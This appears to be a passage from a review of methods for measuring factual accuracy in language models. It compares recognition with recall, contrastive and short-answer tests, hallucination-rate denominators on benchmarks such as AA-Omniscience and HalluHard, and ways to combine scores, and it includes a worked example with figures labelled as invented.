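*Mind the Gap* (2024) reports that language models gain almost nothing on factual questions by checking their own answers. Qwen-2 models answered 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real web searches, and then rated their answers. Keeping the answers with the best ratings improved accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The gain was at most 0.3 points for the largest model, which had 72 billion parameters and got 41 percent of its answers right. The proposed explanation is that a model needs the same knowledge to check an answer as to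 produce it.

Davidson and colleagues reply that the questions probably concern facts the models had seen often enough for the gap to close. This can only be part of the explanation, because the largest model got most of the answers wrong. The two studies also used different kinds of wrong answers. A model that checks its own answers has to reject mistakes it was likely to write. Davidson and colleagues instead altered the true figures without regard to what the model was likely to write, which makes the true figures easier to recognise.

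The wording of a question can also widen the gap. In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked models, for example, whether John Lennon died in Liverpool and where in Liverpool he died. They used only facts that a model had already confirmed in their true form. On art questions with a closely related false detail, Qwen1.5-14B rejected the falsehood 81 percent of the time in yes-or-no questions but only 39 percent in open ones. But the open questions assume the falsehood is true, so the result also depends on how readily a model contradicts the person asking.

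### Answers that a model never writes

In 2025, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used ranking to define knowledge itself. They collected many possible answers to a question and sorted them into correct and incorrect ones. A scoring method S gives each answer a score based on the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

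K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, b)]

Here q is the question, Ω is the set of all pairs, and a and b are the correct and incorrect answers in a pair. A model knows the fact fully if K is 1, meaning that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

The definition is stricter than FACTOR's, which compares a true sentence with three false ones. To find difficult wrong answers, the researchers had three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each question 1,000 times. The questions, about 1,700 in total, were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

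The researchers compared several methods of scoring an answer. The first used the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second adjusted this probability for length, as FACTOR does. The third showed the model the answer and measured how likely the model was to reply that the answer was true. The last used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct by looking at the model's internal activity.

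One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The model, Gemma-2-9B, gave "BMW" a 76 percent probability and "Volvo" 1 percent. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
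| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | **8 of 8** | **1** |

The probe gave the best rankings for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40 percent higher than the best other method's, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than using the probability that it would write that answer.

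For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 attempts were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9 percent of all questions, or about one in six of those where every attempt had failed. In 7.2 percent of all questions, the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly and practically never write it. But they base this on rankings from a classifier that they trained on labelled answers to other questions. When they ranked answers by the model's own probability of writing them, adding the missing correct answer to the candidates never helped. This is almost inevitable, because an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts usually has a lower probability than the wrong answers that do.

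If the false versions in a contrastive test are mistakes that the tested model tends to make, ranking the versions by total probability will largely agree with what the model writes. FACTOR's false sentences come from another model, so they may not include the falsehood that the tested model is most likely to write.

The probe's advantage was also less useful in practice than its ranking results imply. Greedy decoding gave the right answer 21.2 percent of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7 percent, a small gain not far from the near-zero gains in *Mind the Gap*. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the candidates had always included the correct answer.

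Later studies give reasons to be careful about probes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that using the model's internal activity improved a classifier's predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 percentage points over the prompt alone. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes in the usual setting, where a model writes an answer and the probe judges it. The same study did find a small amount of hidden information in a task about positions on a grid, designed so that the proposed answer alone revealed nothing about whether it was correct.

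These studies mostly predict whether a single answer is right, rather than ranking rival answers to the same question. They do not overturn Gekhman and colleagues' result, but they show that a probe can succeed for reasons other than hidden knowledge.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) judged models only by their answers, without using probes, so they could include commercial models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models and collected more than four million answers.

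To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia passage that led up to the fact, cut off just before the answer. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about it. To test whether the model could recall the fact without the passage, they asked a direct question and a reverse question, each in two wordings. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where Oasis played its first show, and the reverse question is which band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

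The model answered every question eight times. If g(q) is the share of correct answers among those that a grader could mark as correct or incorrect, then

a fact is encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage

a fact is known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts by this measure. But they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first, and about 11 or 12 percent even with reasoning. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 percent at 27 billion.

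The two definitions create part of this gap. A fact counts as encoded after one success, but it counts as known only if the model passes four questions. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It will appear to have encoded 99 percent of the facts but to know only 66 percent. In practice, results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but the headline figures still exaggerate how much harder recall is than storage.

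Comparisons between groups of facts are more convincing because the same definitions apply to each group. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from popular pages and 94.5 percent of those from obscure pages. Among the encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6 percent of the popular ones but 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. Low scores on rare facts may therefore come more from difficulty recalling them than from missing knowledge, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

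Reverse questions gave a similar result. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models evidently had some record of the connection in both directions, even when they could not produce the name.

In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that they had not encoded. If reasoning worked mainly through lucky guesses, there would be no obvious reason for such a large difference. Reasoning also made answers more consistent, whereas simply trying more possibilities would have made them less consistent. Since the facts required no chain of deductions, Calderon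 and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored.

Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that extra reasoning did not help GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 produce more facts. First, Davidson and colleagues compared low effort with medium effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared no reasoning with the default setting. Most of the benefit may come from the first few steps of reasoning. Second, the facts differ. A model can recall the name of a club by reasoning about the band and its home city, but few related facts would help it recall the score of an old basketball game.

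### Giving the model the first token

If a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it, a small hint might be enough for it to give the right answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. The idea comes from experiments in which people who cannot quite remember a word recall it after hearing its first sound.

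The experiment tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. Giving a model the first token of the correct answer as a hint corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors, depending on the model. The main results leave out one-token answers, since the hint would then be the whole answer. A random token made every model less accurate, so the benefit did not come simply from starting the answer.

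A hint also provides information. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer, matching the tokens so that the model was similarly likely to write either one. They used only questions where the model had given the correct first token a low probability.

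Both hints usually changed the answer. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, gave a different answer 74 percent of the time after the correct start and 78 percent after the wrong one. But the four models tested were more certain of the words that followed the correct start in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. So the models had some information about the right answer beyond its type and the likelihood of its first token, though in many cases not enough to favour the right answer.

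The models could rarely use this information without help. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it was most certain of. One of the resulting answers was correct for two thirds of the questions, but the model usually chose its own wrong start. Accuracy rose no more than with an ordinary search for the most probable answer.

The study also found that uncertainty was highest at the first token of an answer and fell sharply afterwards. In Llama-3.1 8B, the uncertainty at that token separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average uncertainty over the whole answer. FACTOR's mean score can give this token too little weight, as in the Ouagadougou example. A contrastive test that gave more weight to the first differing token might better predict what a model writes, but this would need testing.

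### What recognition shows about knowledge

One interpretation of these experiments is that a model often knows a fact but fails to produce it. The other is that recognising an answer is easier than producing it and should not count as knowing the fact. The two interpretations differ partly over the meaning of "know", but they also lead to different predictions.

If a model has stored a fact and only fails to retrieve it, it should be able to recover the fact without being told anything new. Calderon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of this, because reasoning adds no outside information and recovered stored facts far more often than other facts. The matched hints also support this, although the preference for the correct start was modest. It is also hard to explain as missing knowledge the SLAQ facts that a model gets right when asked about them alone but wrong in a longer answer,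 since the model had to produce the answer both times.

If models do better at recognition only because it is easier, the advantage should shrink after a correction for guessing and when the wrong options are more plausible. The average results for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 fit the first prediction, and *Mind the Gap* reports results that fit the second. The updated facts give another reason not to treat recognition as knowledge, because a model that accepts both the old answer and the new one has a record of each but does not identify which is correct.

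The options in a multiple-choice test can also give the answer away, as some of FACTOR's false variants do. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a small model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question reached high accuracy on popular tests. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that answering from the options alone is not always a shallow trick, and that a model's written reasoning can help show when it is. But a model can reason sensibly from the options to the right answer without remembering the fact. This makes the multiple-choice results on reverse questions less persuasive than the results on reasoning, where the model had no options.

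Both interpretations are probably right about different facts. The distinction affects how a developer might fix an error. More training data could supply a missing fact, while a stored fact may need better retrieval or more reasoning. For someone measuring how often a model states facts correctly, an answer the model can only recognise is still a failure, because a user who asks for the answer can't provide it for the model to recognise.

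FACTOR tests something closer to recognition than to recall. It gives the model the passage that came before the fact, as Calderon and colleagues do when they test for storage, and also the finished sentence. Both make the task easier than answering a question from memory. A high FACTOR score is therefore better evidence that a model has some record of the facts than that it will state them. The annotators' results on GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B are what one would expect if many of those facts were stored but hard to recall, or if the false sentences were easy to reject. The FACTOR score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

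## Combining the methods into one assessment

Each method catches some errors that the others miss, so evaluators can use one to fill the gaps in another. For example, a FACTOR score measures only whether a model ranks facts above false alternatives, and short questions about the same facts test whether the model can also state them.

| Method | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
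|---|---|---|
| Contrastive test | A newly pretrained model prefers a false version of an obscure fact | The model ranks the truth first but writes some other falsehood |
| Short-answer test | The model guesses when it should decline | The model answers correctly but gets the same fact wrong in a longer text |
| Fact-checking of free text | The model invents a detail that nobody thought to test | The model leaves out important facts |
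| Free text compared with a fixed list of facts | The model omits a listed fact, or gets it wrong only when writing at length | The model adds false claims that are not on the list |

Muhlgay and colleagues called contrastive tests and the fact-checking of free text complementary. Short questions can also complement fact-checking. For example, in the training study by Amatya and colleagues, FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell sharply while its F1@K rose.

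### One score or several

A hospital that needs one model has to weigh the results somehow, and a published formula for combining them into one score at least makes the weights visible. A combined score can also be harder to exploit than its parts. F1@K, for example, penalized FAITH's nearly empty biographies, which had the best precision.

The average of these factuality scores isn't a percentage of any one thing, because each score measures a share of something different. FACTOR accuracy is a share of test examples, FActScore is based on shares of claims, and AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model did not get right.

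HalluHard has this problem within a single benchmark because its overall rate averages the share of faulty claims in three fields with the share of faulty answers in programming. One invented function makes a whole programming answer count as faulty, while one invented court ruling counts as only one faulty claim among several.

The average also hides differences that matter to users. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 has an overall failure rate of 30.2 percent and GPT-5.2-thinking 38.2 percent. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* summarises both as about 30 percent. But GPT-5.2-thinking failed on 15.8 percent of programming answers and Claude on 29.0 percent, so a software company that chose by the average would pick the model that did worse at programming.

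The weight given to wrong answers can change which model ranks first. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 percent of questions right and about 12 percent wrong, and Gemini 4 Argon gets 48 percent right and about 2 percent wrong. The Omniscience Index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so Claude leads 67 to 46. If it subtracted nine points, Claude would score about −29 and Gemini about 30. The order changes once the penalty is slightly more than three points.

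Models can also reach similar scores for different reasons. When AA-Omniscience appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to high accuracy. A developer who saw only the index score could not tell whether a model needed more knowledge or more caution.

A combined score is therefore most useful when its weights reflect a particular use and the evaluator publishes the parts as well.

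### Comparing AA-Omniscience with HalluHard

AA-Omniscience tests models on short questions they must answer from memory, while HalluHard checks cited claims in longer conversations. Both report a "hallucination rate", but with different denominators. The table shows percentages for two models tested on both benchmarks, and for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The third and fourth columns of figures are calculated from the first two, taking partially correct answers into account only for GLM-5.2.

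| Model | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Wrong answers, of attempted questions | HalluHard average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 81 | 49 | 56 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 88 | 40 | 43 | 61.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 | 28 | 21 | 45 | |

GPT-5 has a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience but a higher one on HalluHard. The denominator of the AA-Omniscience rate, which is the number of questions a model did not answer correctly, is enough to explain this reversal. Gemini answered more questions correctly, so its denominator was smaller. As a share of attempted questions, Gemini gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, which matches the order on HalluHard.

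This comparison is rough. The gap on HalluHard is less than 3 points, and the reasoning settings may not match, since Fan and colleagues used each model's default. The 64.8 percent rate is for GPT-5 with reasoning, and the rate without it was 71.8 percent. Temperature is less of a concern, because Fan and colleagues found that it had little effect on the rates.

Access to search matters much more, since it halved Claude Opus 4.5's average on HalluHard. Fan and colleagues reported no results with search for Gemini, because their judge could not open the links it returned, or for the open models, whose standard interfaces had no built-in search. A fair ranking of all the models therefore has to use the results without search.

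GLM-5.2 shows how a low hallucination rate can give the wrong impression. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) lists hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 28 percent for GLM-5.2 and 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its subtitle says that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more. The 28 percent figure is correct, but GLM-5.2 attempted only 47 percent of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). It got nearly half of those wrong and scored only 4 on the Omniscience Index.

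The ratio of three also doesn't apply to the number of wrong answers. For example, if GPT-5.5 got half the questions right, a hallucination rate of 86 percent would mean it was wrong on 43 percent of all questions, about twice GLM-5.2's 21 percent.

The GLM model in HalluHard's results, with an average of 77.1 percent, is GLM-4.7. Fan and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, four months before Artificial Analysis reported on GLM-5.2. The GLM results on the two benchmarks are for different models, so they cannot show that GLM-5.2 does well on AA-Omniscience and badly on HalluHard.

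Even if GLM-5.2 had the same HalluHard rate as GLM-4.7, 77 percent, the different denominators would explain only part of the gap between that and its 28 percent on AA-Omniscience. Counting wrong answers as a share of attempts raises the AA-Omniscience rate to 45 percent, about a third of the way to 77. The rest would have to come from other differences between the tests, such as HalluHard's citation requirement. Declining difficult questions might also lower GLM-5.2's rate less in long answers, where models seem to abstain less.

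### Test suites with several parts

*The FACTS Leaderboard* combines four tests into one FACTS Score and also lists the result of each:

- Parametric tests factual questions that a model answers from memory.
- Search tests answers that a model gives with the help of a search tool.
- Grounding tests whether a response agrees with a supplied document.
- Multimodal tests questions about images that also require knowledge of the world.

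The separate scores can help identify a weakness. A model with a low Parametric score and a high Search score probably depends on its search tool, so it may be a poor choice for a device without internet access. A higher FACTS Score does not necessarily mean that a model states more facts correctly from memory, because the score also includes Grounding, which measures faithfulness, and Multimodal, which depends partly on how well a model interprets images.

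HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, also combines several tests, including short questions based on Wikipedia, prompts for long answers on Wikipedia topics, and questions about things that do not exist. The questions about nonexistent things test whether a model declines to describe something invented, such as a made-up animal. A list of true facts cannot measure this behavior.

Bang and colleagues define hallucination relative to what a model learned in training, so they have to assume that the training data included the Wikipedia articles. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned something different from another source. A claim that contradicts Wikipedia could then agree with the training data. This matters less for factuality, where such a claim counts as an error whether or not it agrees with the training data.

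Both suites use different facts in each part, so they can't show whether a model gets a particular fact right in a short answer and wrong in a long one. They can show that a model is better at one task than another.

### Reference facts and paired prompts

FactRBench, published in 2025 with a fact-checker called VeriFact, measures both the share of claims in a model's free text that are correct (precision) and the share of a fixed list of reference facts that the text includes (recall). The reference facts come from answers written by people and by strong language models.

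Measuring recall against a reference list of facts fills a gap in F1@K, which counts any supported claim towards recall. A biography of Mary I that left out how she became queen would have lower recall if that fact were on the list. On FactRBench, larger models in the same family had higher precision and recall, but a model with high precision did not always have high recall.

The recall score depends on the quality of the reference list. If the people and models that supplied the facts all missed something important, an answer that includes it gets no credit for recall. A list can also contain minor details that a good answer would leave out. Subject experts should therefore review the list before an evaluator treats every omission as a fault.

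UNCLE, another benchmark from 2025, pairs short questions with long prompts about the same facts and tests whether models express uncertainty when they should. Models did this poorly in long answers. The pairing addresses a weakness in the evidence from HalluHard, where models often abstained on short questions, but those questions were not about the same facts as the long answers. SLAQ, which has a similar design, complements UNCLE by measuring whether the answers are correct.

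### What OpenAI reported for GPT-5

Developers' own reports can show how much a fact-checking score depends on the prompts and tools. OpenAI published GPT-5's hallucination rates on FActScore's biographies and two parts of LongFact. On the biographies, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 3.7 percent without web access, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and 1.0 percent with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

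The other models in the charts differed more. Without browsing, the highest rate on biographies was 37.7 percent. With browsing, no model in the chart exceeded 5.7 percent on any of the three sets of prompts, although that chart covers five models instead of seven. Tests with browsing can make models look much more alike than they do when they answer from memory.

On HalluHard, the same GPT-5 model with reasoning had an average rate of 64.8 percent without search. This figure and the 3.7 percent both come from checking long answers, so the gap between them is not explained by a difference between fact-checking and short questions. A developer's report is easier to interpret if it describes the subjects, the judge and any citation requirement, and gives results with and without search.

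### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator wants to know how well a model can write about 20 medicines and chooses ten important facts about each, or 200 in total. The model takes three tests on the same facts:

- **Ranking:** The model ranks a true sentence against three false ones for every fact. It ranks 150 true sentences first.
- **Short answers:** It answers a direct question about every fact. It gets 100 right and 60 wrong, and declines 40.
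- **Free text:** It writes an overview of each medicine. The overviews mention 60 of the listed facts and state 45 of them correctly.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 150/200 | 75% |
| Ranking accuracy, corrected for guessing | (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75 | **67%** |
| Short-answer accuracy | 100/200 | **50%** |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 100/160 | 62.5% |
| Coverage of the list in free text | 60/200 | **30%** |
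| Precision on the listed facts it mentions | 45/60 | **75%** |
| Factual recall in free text | 45/200 | 22.5% |

The corrected ranking score corresponds to about 133 facts, 33 more than the model can produce when asked. The model may have stored some of the extra facts without being able to recall them, or the false sentences may have been too easy to reject. The evaluator could repeat the test with false sentences that are more plausible. If the gap nearly disappeared, the original false sentences were probably too easy.

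Precision in free text is higher than accuracy on the short questions. The model may be more accurate when it writes at length, or it may mostly mention facts that it also gets right on the short questions. To find out which, the evaluator compares the results of both methods for the 60 facts that appear in the overviews.

| | Right in free text | Wrong in free text |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the short answer** | 42 | 6 |
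| **Wrong or declined in the short answer** | 3 | 12 − 3 = 9 |

The model answered 48 of these 60 facts correctly when asked, or 80 percent, but only 52 of the other 140, or 37 percent. It therefore tends to write about facts it also gets right when asked, which explains the high precision in free text. On the same 60 facts, its writing was 75 percent accurate, slightly below the 80 percent for its short answers. This difference comes from six facts that it got wrong only in free text and three that it got right only there, so it could easily be due to chance.

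Coverage is low even though the model could answer questions about 52 facts that it never mentioned, so the overviews leave out much that it knows. This may be acceptable in a short overview, but not if the missing facts include dangerous side effects. The evaluator could ask for overviews that cover side effects and check whether the model then includes them. If it does, a better prompt may be enough to fix the problem.

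The overviews also contain 340 claims that are not on the list. A fact-checker finds support for 272 of them, or 80 percent. Some of the 68 rejected claims may be true, since Amatya and colleagues found that people confirmed only 65 percent of VeriScore's rejections. A pharmacist could check all 68 by hand, along with a sample of the accepted claims. This could reveal a serious error that the evaluator did not think to list, such as an invented dose.

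Averaging the four figures in bold would give about 55 percent. Suppose a new prompt makes the model mention 160 of the listed facts, and it gets 88 right. Coverage rises to 80 percent, precision falls to 55 percent, and the average rises to 63 percent. The overviews now contain 88 correct statements of listed facts instead of 45, but also 72 false ones instead of 15, so they may have become more dangerous even though the average rose.

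The sample also limits what the evaluator can conclude. If the model's results on each fact were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for short-answer accuracy and 11 for precision on the 60 mentioned facts. The true margins are probably wider, because a model that knows one fact about a medicine is more likely to know others about it.

### Choosing a model for a domain

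A buyer comparing models for a particular field will usually learn most by asking them short questions about facts from that field and fact-checking their longer answers to the kinds of requests users will make. The short questions let the buyer compare models, and the longer answers reveal errors the buyer did not anticipate. Contrastive tests are less useful here because many commercial models don't provide the necessary probabilities.

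The models should have the same tools in the test as in use. The buyer should also decide beforehand how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with a refusal. Otherwise the buyer may be tempted to choose the penalty after seeing the results, and a small change in it can put another model first.

Public leaderboards can help a buyer make a shortlist of models. AA-Omniscience, for example, reports results by field as well as overall. Developers may have trained their models on the published questions, but Artificial Analysis found little sign of this. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the private scores were 0.2 points higher on average. A buyer's own questions are still more relevant, and keeping them private prevents developers from training on them.

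### Tracking a model during training

Contrastive tests are most useful during pretraining, because they take little compute and work before a model can follow instructions. Short questions become useful once the model can answer them reliably. The developer can then fact-check longer answers at major stages, recording how many claims they make and how much of a fixed list they cover.

Combining the methods helps explain why a score has changed. If ranking improves but short answers do not, the model may be starting to store facts that it cannot yet produce, as in Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts. If precision in free text rises while short-answer accuracy stays the same and coverage falls, the model is probably leaving out more of its doubtful claims. A rise in all of these measures would be much better evidence that the model has learned more facts.

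The developer should keep the judge, the source of evidence and the value of K the same throughout. If the judge has to change, the new judge should rescore some of the old answers so that the developer can separate its effect from that of training.

### Auditing a deployed assistant

An audit should start with a sample of the assistant's real answers, because these show which mistakes reach users. An automatic fact-checker can examine many claims, and people can check some of its verdicts, including those on claims it accepted. If the assistant cites sources, the audit should test separately whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim.

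Automatic checks are cheap enough to repeat. Fan and colleagues spent about $0.11 on searches to check roughly 120 claims in ten answers, and more than that on the judge model. The total was about a third of the cost of using an OpenAI model that ran its own web searches.

A small set of fixed questions is also useful, because users' requests change from week to week. A fall in precision on real answers could mean the assistant has become less accurate or that people are asking harder questions. If accuracy on the fixed questions falls at the same time, the assistant is the more likely cause. The auditor can run these questions daily, as Full Fact did, and update the reference answers when the facts change. Ranking tests add little at this stage, because they test the model without the search tools and instructions that also affect what the assistant tells its users.
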